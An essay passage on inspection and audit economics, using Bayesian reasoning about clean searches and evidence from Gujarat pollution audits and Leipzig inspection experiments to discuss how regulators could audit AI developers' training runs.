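A search that finds nothing is almost worthless as evidence if the agency expects good concealment. Suppose an agency starts with an 80% probability that a secret programme exists and thinks a search would miss it 90% of the time. One search that finds nothing lowers the probability only to 78%. Ten independent searches that all found nothing would lower it to 58%. But if all ten would miss a programme for the same reason, such as an underground site the agency doesn't know about, the other nine would add no evidence.

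The agency would be right to discount each clean result, but it shouldn't leave its estimate at 80% by treating the lack of findings as a sign of excellent concealment. A programme that doesn't exist produces no findings, so a clean result can't make a programme more likely unless inspectors would find something more often when there was no programme than when there was one.

The audits in Gujarat show a way to make clean results more useful, because rechecks measured how often an ordinary clean result was wrong. An arms control inspectorate could do something similar by hiding harmless test objects, with the host's consent, and recording how many its teams find. This would still overstate the teams' ability to catch a real violator who hid things better than the testers did.

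### Belief after an alarm

The central prediction of O'Neill's paper is about how convincing an alarm is before and after a developer learns of a better monitor. This prediction is harder to test than the effect of penalties. The Leipzig inspectors had no doubtful alarms to judge, because each inspection revealed whether a theft had occurred. The Gujarat audit experiment mainly measured the accuracy of readings and the amount of pollution, not how strongly officials believed an alarm.

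A laboratory experiment could test the prediction by giving inspectors O'Neill's two indicators. After each alarm, the inspector would state how likely a violation was before deciding whether to respond. Potential violators would learn about the improvement in only some sessions. If participants behaved as the model predicts, the share of correct alarms would fall from 63% to 50% when the improvement was public and rise to 90% when it was secret.

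Reliably detecting the difference between 63% and 50% would take about 220 independent alarms per condition. This is feasible, since the Leipzig experiment recorded 2,940 decisions by inspectors. A study would need more alarms if each participant contributed several.

The experiment would test separately whether a public upgrade deters potential violators enough to make alarms less reliable, and whether inspectors notice. Since people learn slowly in these games, inspectors might keep trusting alarms after the upgrade had made half of them false. They might also believe that everyone had become honest when cheating had hardly changed.

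### From factories to AI developers

The audit experiment applies most directly to AI because its main finding was about auditors' incentives. An auditor that an AI developer chooses and pays has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat, and perhaps a stronger one. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a team at that limit would lose about 7% of its work if one client left, while an auditor with only three large AI developers as clients would lose a third.

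Random assignment is harder when there are few developers and few qualified auditors. Paying auditors centrally and rechecking their work are easier to copy. In a training-run audit, a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests if the developer had kept the necessary records. Pollution usually continues after an auditor's visit and can be measured again, but a training run may be over and its records gone by the time the second team arrives.

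The false readings in Gujarat also suggest a check that needs no alarm. If developers repeatedly declare training runs just below a legal limit, a regulator should examine whether the declarations are accurate. The pattern may be innocent, because a developer may plan its runs to stay under the limit. The plants in Gujarat could also have been staying just under their limit, and only the rechecks showed that they were not.

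Rates from factories or students are much less useful. With hundreds of plants, Duflo and colleagues could estimate a fall in violations of six percentage points. Among ten AI developers, the same fall would be about half a developer, so a regulator can't measure deterrence by comparing violation rates before and after an upgrade. Its prior will depend mainly on what it knows about each developer's projects, finances and controls.

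Large developers can afford lawyers and analysts to estimate the risk of being caught, so they should respond to incentives more consistently than students do. Their regulator may still be slow to adjust. In the Leipzig experiment, the heavy penalty made theft unprofitable because inspectors kept checking too often. A developer in the students' position who noticed this would have stopped stealing altogether. Heavier penalties could therefore deter such a developer even more than they deterred the students, as long as the regulator didn't cut its inspections.

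Both sides can learn from repeated inspections, but slowly. A developer inspected every quarter needs almost four years to gain as much experience as a Leipzig participant had with one penalty in 15 rounds. In that time, the chips, the monitors and the staff on both sides will probably change, and each change makes earlier inspections a less reliable guide to later ones.
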